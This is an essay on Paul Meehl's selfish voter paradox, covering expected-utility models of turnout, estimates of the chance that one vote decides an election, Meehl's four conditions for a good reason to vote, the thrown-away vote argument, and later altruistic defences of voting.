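# Paul Meehl's "Selfish Voter Paradox" and the idea that one person's vote is evidence of how others vote

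## The argument that voting is irrational, 1957 to 1976

The selfish voter paradox is a problem in political theory about why anyone should vote in a large election. One ballot almost never changes who wins, and voting always takes some time and effort, so a person who cares only about their own gains seems to have no reason to vote. The American psychologist Paul Meehl named the problem in *The Selfish Voter Paradox and the Thrown-Away Vote Argument* (1977). He argued that purely economic models of a selfish, rational voter are incoherent, that a good reason to vote has to include an ethical principle, and that warnings against "throwing away" a vote on a minor party therefore lose most of their force. Other writers have since argued that deciding to vote gives a person evidence that similar people will vote too, which might make voting worthwhile even though one ballot has almost no effect.

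Meehl attacked an argument that economists and political scientists had developed over the previous twenty years. It goes back to Anthony Downs's *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), which treats the citizen much as economists treat a consumer. The citizen estimates the benefits he would get from each party if it governed for the next term, and the difference is his "expected party differential". If the difference favours one party, he prefers that party. If it is zero, he stays at home.

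The differential overstates what a vote is worth, since the same party will probably win whatever this one citizen does. Downs therefore multiplied it by the probability that the vote would be decisive, and judged the result "nearly infinitesimal" under most circumstances. Keith Dowding points out in *Is it Rational to Vote?* (2005) that Downs worried more about ignorance than about abstention, because a person whose ballot will not matter has little reason to study the issues. Dowding thinks the compact formula that people now attach to Downs's name owes more to the economist Gordon Tullock, writing in 1967, and to William Riker and Peter Ordeshook's *A Theory of the Calculus of Voting* (1968).

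### The calculus of voting

The formula compares expected utilities. The expected utility of an act is the value of each of its possible results, weighted by the probability of that result and added up. Take an election with two candidates. Let B be the benefit to the voter if the preferred candidate wins, C the cost of voting, and p the pivotal probability, meaning the chance that this one ballot changes who wins. Suppose the preferred candidate would win with probability w if the voter stayed at home. Staying at home then has an expected utility of wB. Voting raises the chance of victory to w + p and uses up C, so its expected utility is (w + p)B − C. Subtract the first from the second and w drops out. The voter does better by voting only if

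pB > C.

A ballot is pivotal in two situations. The other votes may be evenly split, so that it breaks the tie, or the preferred candidate may be one vote short, so that it creates a tie. If a coin toss settles ties, the ballot raises the candidate's chance of winning by one half in either case. In a large election the two situations are about equally probable, so p, which is half the sum of their probabilities, is close to the probability of an exact tie.

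### How small p is

One way to calculate p is to treat every other voter's choice as a coin toss, as Owen and Grofman do in *To vote or not to vote* (1984). With 100 million voters who each back either candidate with a probability of exactly one half, p is about 0.00008, or 1 in 12,500, which is larger than most people would guess. But p falls sharply if voters favor one candidate even slightly. If each of N voters backs the leader with probability s, p is multiplied by about e^(−2(N−1)(s−½)²). With s at 0.6, even an electorate of 1,000 gives a p of around 1 in 100 billion. With 100 million voters, an s of 0.501 makes the exponent −200. Dowding repeats an estimate of 10^−90 for a presidential election on roughly that assumption, and concludes that p is too small for the result to give anyone a reason to vote.

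Nobody knows the electorate's lean exactly, though both the hopeful and the hopeless estimates assume that somebody does. Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan (2007), in *Voting as a Rational Choice*, start from the voter's uncertainty. Suppose a close race in which each candidate is expected to get between 47 and 53 per cent of n votes. The final margin could then be up to 6 per cent either way, a range of 0.12n votes. If every margin in that range is about equally probable, the chance of an exact tie is about 1/(0.12n), or 1 in 120,000 for a million voters. So p falls in inverse proportion to the size of the electorate, far more slowly than the leaning coins imply. Edlin and his co-authors call the 10^−90 figure a mistake, and the record supports them. In the past century, fewer than 1,000 votes separated the candidates in more than 500 elections to the US Congress.

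In American presidential elections, which are decided by the electoral college, a ballot decides the outcome only if the voter's state is necessary for victory and the vote there is tied. Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, estimated both chances for 2008 from 10,000 simulated elections, using a forecast of 24 October that drew on the latest polls. California, with 55 electoral votes, had an 18 per cent chance of being necessary, but if it was, the chance of a tie among its millions of voters was only 1 in 100 million. New Hampshire had a less than 1 per cent chance of being necessary, and if it was, the chance of a tie was about 1 in 70,000.

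Multiplying the two gave about 1 in 10 million in the states where a vote counted most (New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado) and closer to 1 in a billion in New York, California and Texas. The average American voter had a 1 in 60 million chance. Hovi (1987), in *The Contradictions of Rational Abstention*, reports that Tullock's figure in 1967 was less than 1 in 10 million, so the people arguing in the 1970s had the scale about right.

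A common objection is that even these odds are too generous, because a one-vote margin would trigger a recount. Ridge (2021) raises it in *Voting for Less than the Best*, though he says he does not know how to calculate the correction. Gelman and his co-authors reject the objection because, when counting is imprecise, a single ballot has a small chance of changing the official result across a range of near-ties. A model that allows for this gives about the same p as the simple one.

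At the average probability of 1 in 60 million, and with a cost of $10 for the time and the journey, a selfish voter's personal gain from one candidate's victory, B, has to exceed $10 × 60 million, or $600 million. The threshold is $100 million in Colorado and about $10 billion in California. If the result is worth $10,000 to someone, which would be a lot for most people, the expected gain from voting at the average probability is about a sixtieth of a cent.

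Several writers have answered that voting takes so little time and effort that nobody counts it, but the effort would have to be very small for this to work. Turnout also falls when voting gets harder. Dowding cites findings that people who live further from the polling station vote less, and that weekend voting raises turnout. Ridge adds that for anyone who means to vote responsibly, learning about the candidates takes much longer than the journey. Another answer is to let B include what other people stand to gain, which Downs's idea of utility allowed and a later defence of voting relies on, but this doesn't make voting rational for a selfish voter.

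### Adding a term for duty

Riker and Ordeshook described the result as an "apparent paradox". Theorists had set out to explain political behaviour as rational choice, and had ended up with the conclusion that the most basic political act is irrational. Their own remedy was to add a term D, for "citizen duty", covering the satisfaction a person gets from the act of voting whoever wins. The rule becomes

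pB + D > C.

D is not multiplied by p, so it does not shrink as the electorate grows. Since pB is only a fraction of a cent, the inequality is effectively D > C, and people vote if the act of voting is worth more to them than it costs.

This annoyed people because if the only sign that somebody has a large D is that he voted, the theory fits any turnout and counts everyone as rational, whether they vote or stay at home. Downs had warned in the opening chapter of *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957) against the "tautological conclusion" that all behaviour is rational because people must have thought it worthwhile. To avoid it, he counted only political goals. A man who votes for a party he doesn't prefer to prevent his wife's tantrums may be sensible, but he is irrational in Downs's model because he is using a political device for a non-political purpose. Satisfaction that has nothing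 to do with who wins would seem to fail the same test, although Dowding finds a version of the D term in Downs's own book.

The political theorist Brian Barry complained in 1970 that D does not explain why some people have this motive and others do not. Edlin and his co-authors make the more practical objection that a fixed taste for voting cannot explain why turnout is higher in close elections and in presidential elections.

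In a short commentary on the paper, Ordeshook (2006) admitted that the question of tautology had arisen, and said that the original aim was only to show that people respond to how close an election is. He also thought the critics were applying a double standard, since nobody accuses an economist of circular reasoning for saying that people go into restaurants because they are hungry. This reply is fair but incomplete. Hunger is a respectable explanation because one can find out whether people are hungry without seeing whether they go into a restaurant. Researchers can similarly measure duty separately from voting, by asking people about it. Dowding cites work showing that rain keeps people away from the polls only if they have a weak sense of civic duty, a result that could have come out otherwise.

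So D probably measures something real, but it leaves out why people enjoy voting. Ridge observes that many of them enjoy it because they think they are doing something virtuous for some further reason. If that reason is a bad one, their enjoyment is based on a mistake.

### Minimax regret

Ferejohn and Fiorina (1974), in *The Paradox of Not Voting*, kept the selfish voter but changed the decision rule. They suggested that voters face uncertainty, meaning that the probabilities are unknown, and that calculating expected utility is therefore the wrong method. They proposed minimax regret instead, a rule due to the statistician L. J. Savage. Mayer and Good (1975), in *Is Minimax Regret Applicable to Voting Decisions?*, define the regret of an act as the difference between what it yields and the best one could have got by knowing the true situation in advance. A person who follows the rule chooses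 the act whose largest possible regret is smallest.

For a two-candidate race with a coin toss for ties, there are four situations the voter might be in.

| The race without this ballot | Payoff from voting | Payoff from abstaining | Regret from voting | Regret from abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred candidate ahead | B − C | B | C | 0 |
| Exact tie | B − C | B/2 | 0 | B/2 − C |
| One vote behind | B/2 − C | 0 | 0 | B/2 − C |
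| Two or more votes behind | −C | 0 | C | 0 |

The table assumes that C is less than half of B, as do Ferejohn and Fiorina, who think this excludes only people who find voting exceptionally hard or hardly care who wins. The worst regret from voting is C, when the trip is wasted. The worst regret from abstaining is B/2 − C, when the ballot would have made or broken a tie. Voting has the smaller worst regret if C < B/2 − C, that is, if C is less than a quarter of B. (Hovi gets the looser condition that C be less than half of B, because he leaves out the coin toss and assumes the missing vote loses the whole election.) If voting costs $10, a voter now needs a stake of just over $40, compared with $600 million under expected utility.

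Minimax regret can make voting rational only because it leaves out p, the probability that one vote decides the election. The entries in the table are the same whether the voter lives in a village of 100 people or a country of 100 million, in Colorado or in California. Ferejohn and Fiorina knew that some scholars reject the distinction between known and unknown probabilities, and replied that it "makes some intuitive sense". It surely does in some settings, but Beck (1975) argued in *The Paradox of Minimax Regret* that although voters cannot calculate the exact chance that their vote will matter, any rational citizen knows that it is minuscule. The rule ignores this, the most relevant thing a voter knows, and so it also cannot explain why close elections draw more voters.

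Tullock's objection was more playful. Ferejohn and Fiorina had shown that in a three-candidate race a voter who follows minimax regret never votes for a second choice. Tullock noted that most American states let voters write in a name, and that his own favourite candidate for president was Gordon Tullock. By the minimax regret rule, he should always vote and write in his own name, and everyone else who would like to be president should do the same.

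Perhaps some people think this way, even if they shouldn't. *An Empirical Examination of the Minimax Hypothesis* (1989) reports a survey in which over a third of respondents sometimes worried that their favourite might lose if they abstained, and those who worried were more likely to say they had voted in 1984. This is weak support for the rule, because someone who overestimates p would have the same worry, and Dowding cites survey evidence that people overestimate it massively.

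### The turnout that remains

None of these repairs addresses the problem that if everyone accepts the argument for abstaining, nobody votes, and a single ballot would then decide the election. Owen and Grofman resolve this by letting each citizen vote with some small probability, set so that just enough people turn up to make pB equal to C. For a cost of $10 and a benefit of $10,000, an exactly even race would draw about 640,000 voters. If the leader has 51 per cent support, the number falls to about 10,000. The American electorate is around 100 million, so turnout would still be below 1 per cent even if selfish voters allowed for each other's reasoning.

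The calculus predicts changes in turnout better than it predicts the level of turnout. Dowding cites 33 studies from a survey of the literature, and 28 of them found that closer elections bring out more voters, as the calculus predicts when p is larger. Barry's reworking of Riker and Ordeshook's data also fits, since closeness mattered most to people with a weaker sense of obligation. But this effect cannot explain why millions of people vote in races that are not close, or in states where the odds of casting the deciding vote are near 1 in a billion. Hovi notes that more than half of the electorate votes in most elections.

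When asked why they vote, people say that they want to express a preference, to help their candidate win, or to do what they ought to do. Dowding finds these answers boring but true. They explain the turnout well enough, but that doesn't show that any of them is a good reason to vote, and the selfish voter can't use the inequality to decide whether one is.

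## Meehl's argument of 1977

Meehl wanted to know whether any of these answers is a good reason. He rejected the answer about helping a candidate to win, at least as people usually mean it, and thought a good reason would have to include a claim about what people ought to do. When he published *The Selfish Voter Paradox and the Thrown-Away Vote Argument*, he was a psychologist at the University of Minnesota Medical School, already known for a 1954 book comparing clinicians' predictions with statistical ones. The paper is one of the few works on politics among the 186 items in the University of Minnesota's *All Publications of Paul E. Meehl*, most of which concern mental illness, psychological testing or the philosophy of science.

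Meehl wrote the article as a dialogue in which a major-party voter argues with a supporter of a third party that has no hope of winning. The third-party supporter speaks for Meehl. Meehl also made much the same argument in ordinary prose in a 1976 report, "Difficulties with economic models of voter behavior".

### Selfish reasons and reasons about a single act

The argument starts from the negligible chance that one person's vote will decide a presidential election, a point that was already familiar in 1977. Goodin and Roberts had written in *The Ethical Voter* (1975), published in the same journal two years earlier, that no rational egoist should bother voting. They borrowed a line from Dr. Frazier, a character created by the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who thinks a man is more likely to die on the way to the polls than to cast the deciding ballot.

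Meehl thought that because one vote is so unlikely to decide an election, two kinds of reason can't make voting rational. He called them egocentric and act-prospective. An egocentric reason counts only the voter's own gains and losses. An act-prospective reason depends on what this one act of voting can be expected to bring about. A man who votes to lower his own taxes has a reason of both kinds. A woman who votes to reduce child poverty isn't being selfish, but her reason is still act-prospective if she is counting on her own ballot to reduce it.

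Even for a selfish voter with $10,000 at stake in an American presidential election, the expected gain from voting is only a fraction of a cent, because one ballot is so unlikely to decide the result. This calculation does not settle the matter for an unselfish voter. In a bigger country, one ballot is less likely to decide the election, but more people benefit if it does, and these two effects might cancel out. Meehl's argument therefore applies to unselfish voters only if the chance is so small that a rational person may ignore it altogether. This may be why his notes cite an article on the mathematician Jacob Bernoulli, who held that people may treat a near-certainty as a certainty for practical purposes.

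Ridge defends the same step. He argues that many everyday decisions carry a tiny risk of something horrible, and that nobody could deliberate at all if they had to weigh every such risk. This is a good reason not to agonise over a trip to the shops, but it is weaker when applied to voting, because elections happen on known dates and a voter has to do the calculation only once.

Meehl's claim about selfish reasons also needs an exception for people who enjoy voting. Their pleasure doesn't depend on who wins, so the small chance of deciding the election doesn't affect it. Ridge sets these people aside as rare, and adds that someone who votes only for enjoyment may as well vote for the candidate she thinks best.

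### The four conditions

Meehl concluded that if voting is rational, it has to rest on an overarching principle that is sociotropic, axionomic, collective-distributive and neutrofactual. The abstract of *The Selfish Voter Paradox and the Thrown-Away Vote Argument* lists these terms without defining them, but their roots and the works he cites give a fair idea of what he meant. Anna, a hypothetical voter in California, had close to a 1 in a billion chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election.

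A sociotropic principle is concerned with the good of society. It excludes Anna's hope of paying less tax, if that is all she cares about, and the satisfaction she gets from voting. It doesn't require her to sacrifice herself, because she is part of society and her interests count too.

"Axionomic" comes from the Greek words for worth and law, and seems to mean that the reason rests on a general ethical rule. Suppose Anna votes because she feels warmly towards her country that morning. Her motive is unselfish, but it gives a neighbour who feels differently no reason to vote. Requiring an axionomic reason also separates Meehl from Riker and Ordeshook, whose D term stands for the satisfaction people get from doing their duty. Meehl's argument depends on the duty itself, which would apply to Anna even if she found voting tedious.

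"Collective-distributive" combines two terms from logic. A statement about a group is collective if it is true of the group as a whole, and distributive if it is true of each member. "The protesters surrounded the building" is collective, and "the protesters wore coats" is distributive. A collective-distributive principle would go from what a group should do together to what each member should do. Meehl's notes cite two well-known works on why selfish people fail to take this step, Garrett Hardin's *The Tragedy of the Commons* and Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action*. Hardin's herdsmen would be better off if they all kept fewer cattle. But each of them gains by adding another animal, because he keeps all the profit from it and bears only a fraction of the damage to the shared pasture. Anna is in a similar position. It may be good for everyone if people like her vote, but she needs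 an ethical principle to get from that to a reason to vote herself.

A neutrofactual principle (the word is presumably modelled on "counterfactual") applies whether or not the person's own act changes the outcome. Anna's reason therefore can't include the thought that her candidate might lose without her vote. The principle applies to her in California just as it would in New Hampshire, where her ballot was about a hundred times more likely to decide the election. She has no cause to regret the trip if her candidate wins or loses by three million votes. This condition excludes the woman who hopes that her own ballot will reduce child poverty, although her reason is sociotropic.

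Anna would meet all four conditions if she reasoned that people who care how their country is governed ought to take part in choosing its government, and that she is one of those people.

It is less clear that a rational voter has to meet all four of Meehl's conditions. Suppose Anna promised her dying father that she would always vote. Her promise is an ethical reason to vote that doesn't depend on the result, and it seems a good one. But it has nothing to do with what any group should do together, and little to do with the good of society. The conditions make more sense as requirements for a reason to vote that applies to people simply as citizens.

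### "Helping" to elect someone

Voters who know their ballot won't decide anything often say it still helps. Meehl rejected this idea "unless formulated in a special way".

However, helping usually makes some difference. If five people are pushing a stalled car and a sixth joins in, the car moves a little faster or the others can push a little less hard. But if a candidate wins by a million votes, one more ballot doesn't change the result. Anna might mean that her candidate would have lost without her vote, which is false. She might mean only that she voted for the winner, which is true but doesn't explain why she should have bothered to vote.

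Brennan and Sayre-McCord (2014), in *Voting and Causal Responsibility*, point out that when a candidate wins by a single vote, however, the winning votes are jointly sufficient and individually necessary for the victory, so each person who cast one can be described as having brought it about. Berker disagrees, arguing in *How Your Vote Determines a Winner* that no vote is ever decisive in a majority election with many voters. Either way, people who say they helped to elect a president are not usually talking about an election won by one vote.

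Votes beyond those needed to win might still help if the margin of victory matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Rationality of Voting* describes a "mandate theory" that a candidate with a bigger lead can get more done in office. An extra ballot would then be more like an extra push on the car. But one ballot adds so little to a lead of a million that Meehl's original objection applies again.

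In the version of helping that fits his four conditions, Anna helps in the sense that she does her part in something her side does together. This version makes no claim about what her single ballot causes. It may be the special formulation he had in mind, but it gives her a reason to vote only if she already has a reason to do her part.

### Why Meehl ignored the newer models

Meehl drafted the article more than three years before it appeared, and economists and political scientists published a good deal about voting in the meantime. He knew of this work but left almost all of it out. In a note he explained that if no egocentric, act-prospective reason for voting is adequate, then amending Downs's theory or the similar one of Buchanan and Tullock won't help, nor will "further manipulations of the formalism." His one example was Ferejohn and Fiorina's paper on minimax regret (he calls it "maximin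 regret"). He thought it interesting and ingenious, but expected readers to agree that it did not affect his criticism.

The note is right if one adds a premise that it leaves out. A voter who follows minimax regret is as selfish as one who follows the older calculus, but minimax regret ignores probabilities, and Meehl's case against the selfish voter begins with a probability. He therefore needs the premise that a rational voter who knows her chance of deciding the election is minuscule must give it correspondingly little weight, which is in effect what Beck had argued against Ferejohn and Fiorina in 1975.

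Meehl called purely economic models of the selfish, rational voter "incoherent", which is a stronger criticism than calling them false. The criticism is fair when a model assumes that this voter goes to the polls to influence the result, because he can't have that reason for voting. A model in which he stays at home is coherent but gets turnout wrong.

### The thrown-away vote

Suppose that Anna's favourite candidate belongs to a minor party. A friend warns her that a vote for a candidate who can't win is thrown away, and urges her to vote for the major-party candidate she likes second best. But if a thrown-away vote is one that doesn't change who wins, then for practical purposes every vote is thrown away, including the friend's. So he can't use this as a reason for Anna to desert her party.

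Ridge puts this as a dilemma, which he calls "Meehl's challenge". In a very large election, either people ought not to vote, because a single vote almost certainly makes no difference, or they ought to inform themselves, think it over and vote for whichever candidate they judge best. Anna's friend takes a position between the two. He thinks she should vote even though her ballot won't decide anything, and choose a candidate as if it would.

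The argument is strong, but a reason too weak to get Anna to the polls can still be a reason to choose one candidate over another. Once she is in the booth, marking one name takes no more effort than marking another. Her chance of deciding the election for the major-party candidate is about 1 in a billion, and for her favourite it is practically zero. If a victory for the major-party candidate over the main rival is worth $10,000 to her, switching gives her an expected gain of a thousandth of a cent. Even so small a gain could decide her vote if she had no reason not to switch.

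Whether she does depends on the principle that brought her to the polls. If the principle is to vote for the candidate she judges best, a thousandth of a cent will not change her vote. If it is only to do her share by turning out, it does not settle whom she votes for, and the tiny chance can still break the tie. Both principles could satisfy Meehl's four conditions, so he needs to show that the right one covers choosing the best candidate as well as turning out.

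Ridge describes Meehl as holding that worries about throwing a vote away are "simply confused". Meehl was more cautious in his paper's abstract, where he wrote that the idea of wasting a vote on a third party is "invalid or of more limited application than generally assumed". He was bolder about the practical effect, and thought that politics might change profoundly if a sizeable minority, such as college students, learned to reject the wasted-vote argument. This is consistent with his claim that one ballot changes nothing, because teaching large numbers of students could change many votes at once.

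### What if everyone did that?

The most familiar principle of the kind Meehl was looking for is that people should not do what they could not want everyone to do. Alcorn, in an essay for the educational foundation Liberty Fund (2023), writes that a Kantian, and many ordinary voters, will use it to answer the paradox of voting by saying that democracy will collapse if everyone abstains. This reply applies even though Anna's own abstention would do no harm.

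The reply also does not assume that the voter's choice is evidence of what other people will do. Meehl's notes cite nothing on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about whether to treat one's own choice as evidence of something already settled, although philosophers had been discussing it in print since 1969 and predicting human behaviour was Meehl's own field.

It is hard to ask what would happen if everyone did the same without first saying what "the same" is. If everyone became a dentist, people would starve, but nobody thinks that dentistry is wrong. More specifically, a dentist practises dentistry in a world that has enough farmers, and everyone could follow that rule without harm. Similarly, it would be a disaster if everyone abstained from voting, but not if everyone followed the rule of abstaining only when enough other people vote. Meehl cites the philosopher David Lyons's *Forms and Limits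 of Utilitarianism* (1965), which has a chapter on this problem of how to describe an action.

Suppose a town has 100 citizens and its democracy works well as long as at least 60 of them vote. They all adopt the rule "abstain if at least 60 others are voting, and otherwise vote". They can all obey it only if exactly 60 people vote. Each voter then sees only 59 others voting, so she has to vote, while each of the other 40 sees 60 people voting and stays at home. Democracy still works well and 40 people are spared a trip to the polls, so this rule has better results than one that requires everyone to vote. Anna knows that millions of other Californians will vote, so she can follow the same sort of rule by staying at home.

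Lyons argued that this happens generally. If the description of an act covers everything that affects its results, including what other people are doing, then asking what would happen if everyone did the same gives the same verdict as asking what this one act will do. That would take Meehl back to the act-prospective reasoning he had rejected. Henry Sidgwick, whose *The Methods of Ethics* Meehl also cites, had already noticed the problem in the case of celibacy. Universal celibacy would end the human race, but a person may choose it knowing that most people won't.

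The writer Julian Sanchez makes the point about elections. He asks why a person who lets her action depend on what others will predictably do isn't back where she started, with a vote that almost certainly won't matter and good reason to stay at home. Anna's friend faces a similar problem. He wants her to leave her party because too few other people will vote for it, but by similar reasoning she needn't vote at all, because plenty of others will. Meehl can still accuse him of inconsistency, even if Meehl's own reason for voting is doubtful.

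The abstract contains no direct answer to Lyons. The closest is its requirement that the principle be neutrofactual, which excludes the words "when enough others vote" because they make the duty depend on whether the act matters. This forbids the exception but doesn't explain why Anna can't have one when the dentist can. Perhaps the best reply is that an exception for her would be unfair. If she stays at home, she benefits from an election that other people took the trouble to hold, whereas the dentist does useful work in return for his food. But fairness might still allow her to take turns with her neighbours and vote in every other election.

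Meehl's colleague Rolf Sartorius, a philosopher at Minnesota, challenged an argument in the ethical part of the dialogue and made him expand it. Sartorius was out of the country when Meehl wrote his notes for *The Selfish Voter Paradox and the Thrown-Away Vote Argument*, and Meehl admitted he did not know whether the longer version would persuade him.

Ridge considers a Kantian argument against a similar exception, the one for hopeless candidates. Suppose everyone adopts the maxim of voting for the candidate they think best unless that candidate has no realistic chance. Nobody can tell who has a realistic chance until they know how the others will vote, and the others are waiting to find out the same thing. The maxim is therefore self-defeating, so perhaps one ought simply to vote for the best candidate. Ridge says that the argument needs a lot more work, and there seems to be an easy way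 round it. Pollsters can ask people whom they think best rather than how they intend to vote. Everyone could then agree to drop any candidate whom fewer than 5 per cent think best, without waiting to learn how the others will vote.

Ridge also considers comparing the results of general rules. A rule of voting for the best candidate would pool people's honest judgements, and would stop two big parties from keeping out better ones because voters are afraid of wasting their votes. He allows that a rule with an exception for hopeless candidates might do better still. In the American presidential election of 2016, Jill Stein of the Green Party and the Libertarian Gary Johnson took about 4 per cent of the vote between them, and Hillary Clinton would have won if 70 per cent of their voters had chosen her. A Stein voter who preferred Clinton to Donald Trump could say that she was voting for the best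 candidate, as she would want everyone to do. She was also voting for Stein while nearly everyone else was divided between Clinton and Trump, and the people who did that could together have kept Trump out by voting for Clinton. Under Meehl's third condition, she has to think about what a group should do together, and if her group is the minor party's supporters, the answer might well be to vote for someone else.

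## Replies to Meehl, 1981 to 2025

Few people have replied to Meehl directly. The most visible legacy of his article is the term "sociotropic", which political scientists now use for voters who respond to the state of the national economy. Kinder and Kiewiet (1981) credit him with the term in a footnote in *Sociotropic Politics*. Writing about American voters, they compared the pocketbook voter, who turns against the governing party when his own finances get worse, with the sociotropic voter, who does so when she thinks the country's economy has got worse.

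Meehl had used "sociotropic" for a reason to vote that concerns the good of society. Kinder and Kiewiet used it for the evidence people consult when they judge a government. A shopkeeper who votes against the government because a national recession will ruin her shop is sociotropic in their sense and selfish in Meehl's. Kinder and Kiewiet also describe voters as looking back at what the governing party has done. They mainly wanted to explain whom people vote for, whereas Meehl wanted to explain why people vote at all.

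Others soon treated the two meanings as one. Kramer (1981), in *The Ecological Fallacy Revisited*, took sociotropic voting to be altruistic and argued that the survey evidence for it was a statistical artefact. Surveys had found only weak links between changes in people's own incomes and how they voted. But incomes also change for reasons unrelated to the government, such as promotion or retirement. Suppose a government's policies cost every voter $500. Any differences in how voters' incomes changed would then come from promotions and the like, so a survey might find no link between income and votes even if everyone was voting about the lost $500. Kramer concluded that the evidence was compatible with self-interest, which he treated as the null hypothesis, the assumption to keep until evidence rules it out.

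Edlin and colleagues cite Meehl in their answer to Kramer. Voting in a large election is rational only to the extent that the voter isn't selfish, so they see no good reason to treat selfish voting as the default. Kramer therefore needed evidence for self-interest too, although the argument doesn't refute him, because real voters may be both selfish and irrational.

### Voting for everyone's benefit

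Edlin and his co-authors agree with Meehl about selfish voters but disagree about unselfish ones. They think the larger total benefit in a bigger country makes up for the smaller chance of deciding the election. The philosopher Derek Parfit had already made this reply to others in *Correspondence* (1981), a letter to a journal. He took the chance of deciding a presidential election to be 1 in 100 million, in a country of 200 million people. The expected benefit of a vote is then twice the benefit to the average American. Voting is therefore worthwhile if the better candidate would bring the average American more than half of what it costs to vote, or more than $5 if voting costs $10. "I must be pretty cynical to doubt this," Parfit wrote. He repeated the reply in his book *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

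Parfit does not mention Meehl in the letter, but he was answering two essays, one of them by Frank Miller and Rolf Sartorius. Sartorius was the colleague who had challenged Meehl's ethical argument. Parfit credited the reply to a book by Brian Barry published in 1965, twelve years before Meehl's article.

Edlin and his co-authors modelled the idea by defining a voter's stake in the result as her own gain plus αN times the average gain per person, where N is the population and α measures how much she values a stranger's dollar relative to her own. The probability that one vote decides the election is roughly proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of people who vote. As the country grows, the selfish part of the expected gain shrinks towards zero, but the unselfish part stays about the same because N and n grow together. In their example of a close race, a third of the population votes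 and the better candidate is worth $10 to each citizen, which gives a single vote an expected public benefit of $250. Someone who values a stranger's dollar at ten cents should vote if it costs her less than $25.

Barnett (2020), in *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome*, reduces the argument to two conditions. Let b be the average benefit per citizen of electing the better candidate, N the number of citizens, c the cost of voting, and d the chance that the ballot makes or breaks a tie. The stakes condition is that b is more than 2c. The chances condition is that d is at least 1/N. The total benefit of electing the better candidate is bN, and a ballot that makes or breaks a tie is worth half of that, because a coin toss settles ties. The expected benefit of voting is therefore

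½ × bN × d ≥ ½ × bN × 1/N = ½b > c.

The first step uses the chances condition and the last uses the stakes condition.

Barnett thinks real elections often meet the stakes condition easily. The US government collects about $10,000 per citizen in tax each year, so a president who spent it 5 per cent more efficiently would be worth $500 per citizen.

Even a much smaller benefit can be enough. Take 300 million citizens, a benefit of $30 each and a voting cost of $10. The total benefit is $9 billion. With d at 1 in 10 million, roughly the chance in the best-placed states in 2008, a vote is worth about $450 to the public. With d at 1 in a billion, as in the safest states, it is worth $4.50, which is less than it costs. Anna, in California, should therefore stay at home unless she thinks the better candidate is worth more than about $67 to the average citizen. (If the 2008 estimates already allow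 for the coin toss, a vote is worth twice as much, but $9 is still less than $10.)

### How probable a tie has to be

The chances condition looks harder to meet. Barnett defends it with an example in which a million other citizens vote and the underdog has a 10 per cent chance of winning. Front-runners who lose usually lose narrowly: in the US Senate elections from 2010 to 2018, the leader in the polls lost twelve times, and only once by more than ten percentage points. Barnett assumes only that at least half of all upsets are by ten points or less. The front-runner then has at least a 5 per cent chance of finishing with between 45 and 50 per cent of the vote, a range that contains about 50,000 possible totals. He also assumes that an exact tie is at least as probable as any particular worse result for the front-runner, which he calls Partial Unimodality. The probability of a tie is therefore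 at least 5 per cent divided by 50,000, or 1 in a million.

Ord (2023), in *Casting the Decisive Vote*, reached a similar result independently and with fewer assumptions. He supposes only that the probabilities of a candidate's possible vote shares rise to a single peak and then fall. On at least one side of 50 per cent there is then no peak, and the probabilities rise steadily towards the tie. The total probability on that side is at least the underdog's chance of winning, u, and it covers about n/2 possible results. The tie is at least as probable as the average one, so

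d ≥ u ÷ (n/2) = 2u/n.

If the underdog has a 10 per cent chance of winning, d is at least 1/(5n), and if the chance is 1 per cent, d is at least 1/(50n). The bound is a fifth of what Barnett gets when everyone votes, because the formula drops his assumption about narrow upsets. The formula covers elections with two candidates and a simple majority, so for an American presidential election one also has to estimate the chance that the voter's state matters. For Anna the bound is very small, because the underdog in California has hardly any chance.

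Liron and Enoch (2023), in *The Case for Voting to Change the Outcomes Is Weaker*, argue against Partial Unimodality. Suppose 4 per cent of voters do whatever a guru tells them. If he sticks with the front-runner, she gets about 52 per cent of the vote, and if he changes his mind, she gets about 48. A tie is then less probable than a four-point defeat. A terrorist attack just before the election, or an error shared by all the pollsters, could have the same effect. They also cite Nate Silver's forecast for the 2014 Senate elections, in which the Republicans were most likely to hold 52 seats but more likely to hold 49 or 50 than 51. That forecast concerns seats, though, and a dip in the probabilities for seats doesn't show a dip in those for votes in any particular state. Liron and Enoch don't estimate how often Partial Unimodality fails, and they accept that people have dismissed voting to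 change the result far too hastily.

Voting can be worthwhile even when the assumption fails. If the better candidate is worth $500 to each person and voting costs $10, d can fall to a twenty-fifth of 1/N before the expected benefit drops to the cost. Most voters also don't know whether the pollsters have made a mistake, or how big it is, and a voter who averages over the possibilities removes much of the dip. Liron and Enoch tentatively suggest that uncertainty about the probabilities themselves is of a different kind, and that she may not simply average it away.

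A bigger problem is probably that the voter may be wrong about which candidate is better. Liron and Enoch mention that this makes her vote worth less, but then set the matter aside. If she has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the $450 falls to $90, because the chance of doing harm cancels most of the chance of doing good. At 51 per cent it falls to $9, which is too little to justify voting. She can improve her odds by studying the candidates, but that takes time and so raises the cost of voting.

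### Ignoring tiny chances

Meehl could accept this arithmetic and still say that a rational person ignores such small chances. Andrew Gelman, one of Edlin's co-authors, responded to this point in the comments under *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (Gelman 2024), a blog post about Ord's formula. According to Gelman, Meehl thought that the exact probability doesn't matter because it is below 0.0001. Gelman replied that the difference between 1 in a million and 1 in a billion matters a lot for making a decision. If the better candidate is worth $9 billion to the country, a vote is worth $9,000 at the first probability and $9 at the second. Gelman allows that Meehl's talk of "quasi-certainty" may make sense as psychology, but thinks it fails when the probability is multiplied by a very large benefit.

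Parfit had already answered the same objection in 1981 with the case of a nuclear engineer. It may be sensible to ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but few people would want an engineer to ignore the same chance of killing a million. In *Reasons and Persons* he added that a reactor has many components. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day, engineers who ignore every such chance will soon have a catastrophe. This later argument relies largely on repetition, which the 1981 version doesn't need, and nobody votes in a million elections. A defender of Meehl could say that a chance of 1 in a million matters and a chance of 1 in 10 million does not, but would then have to explain why the line falls there.

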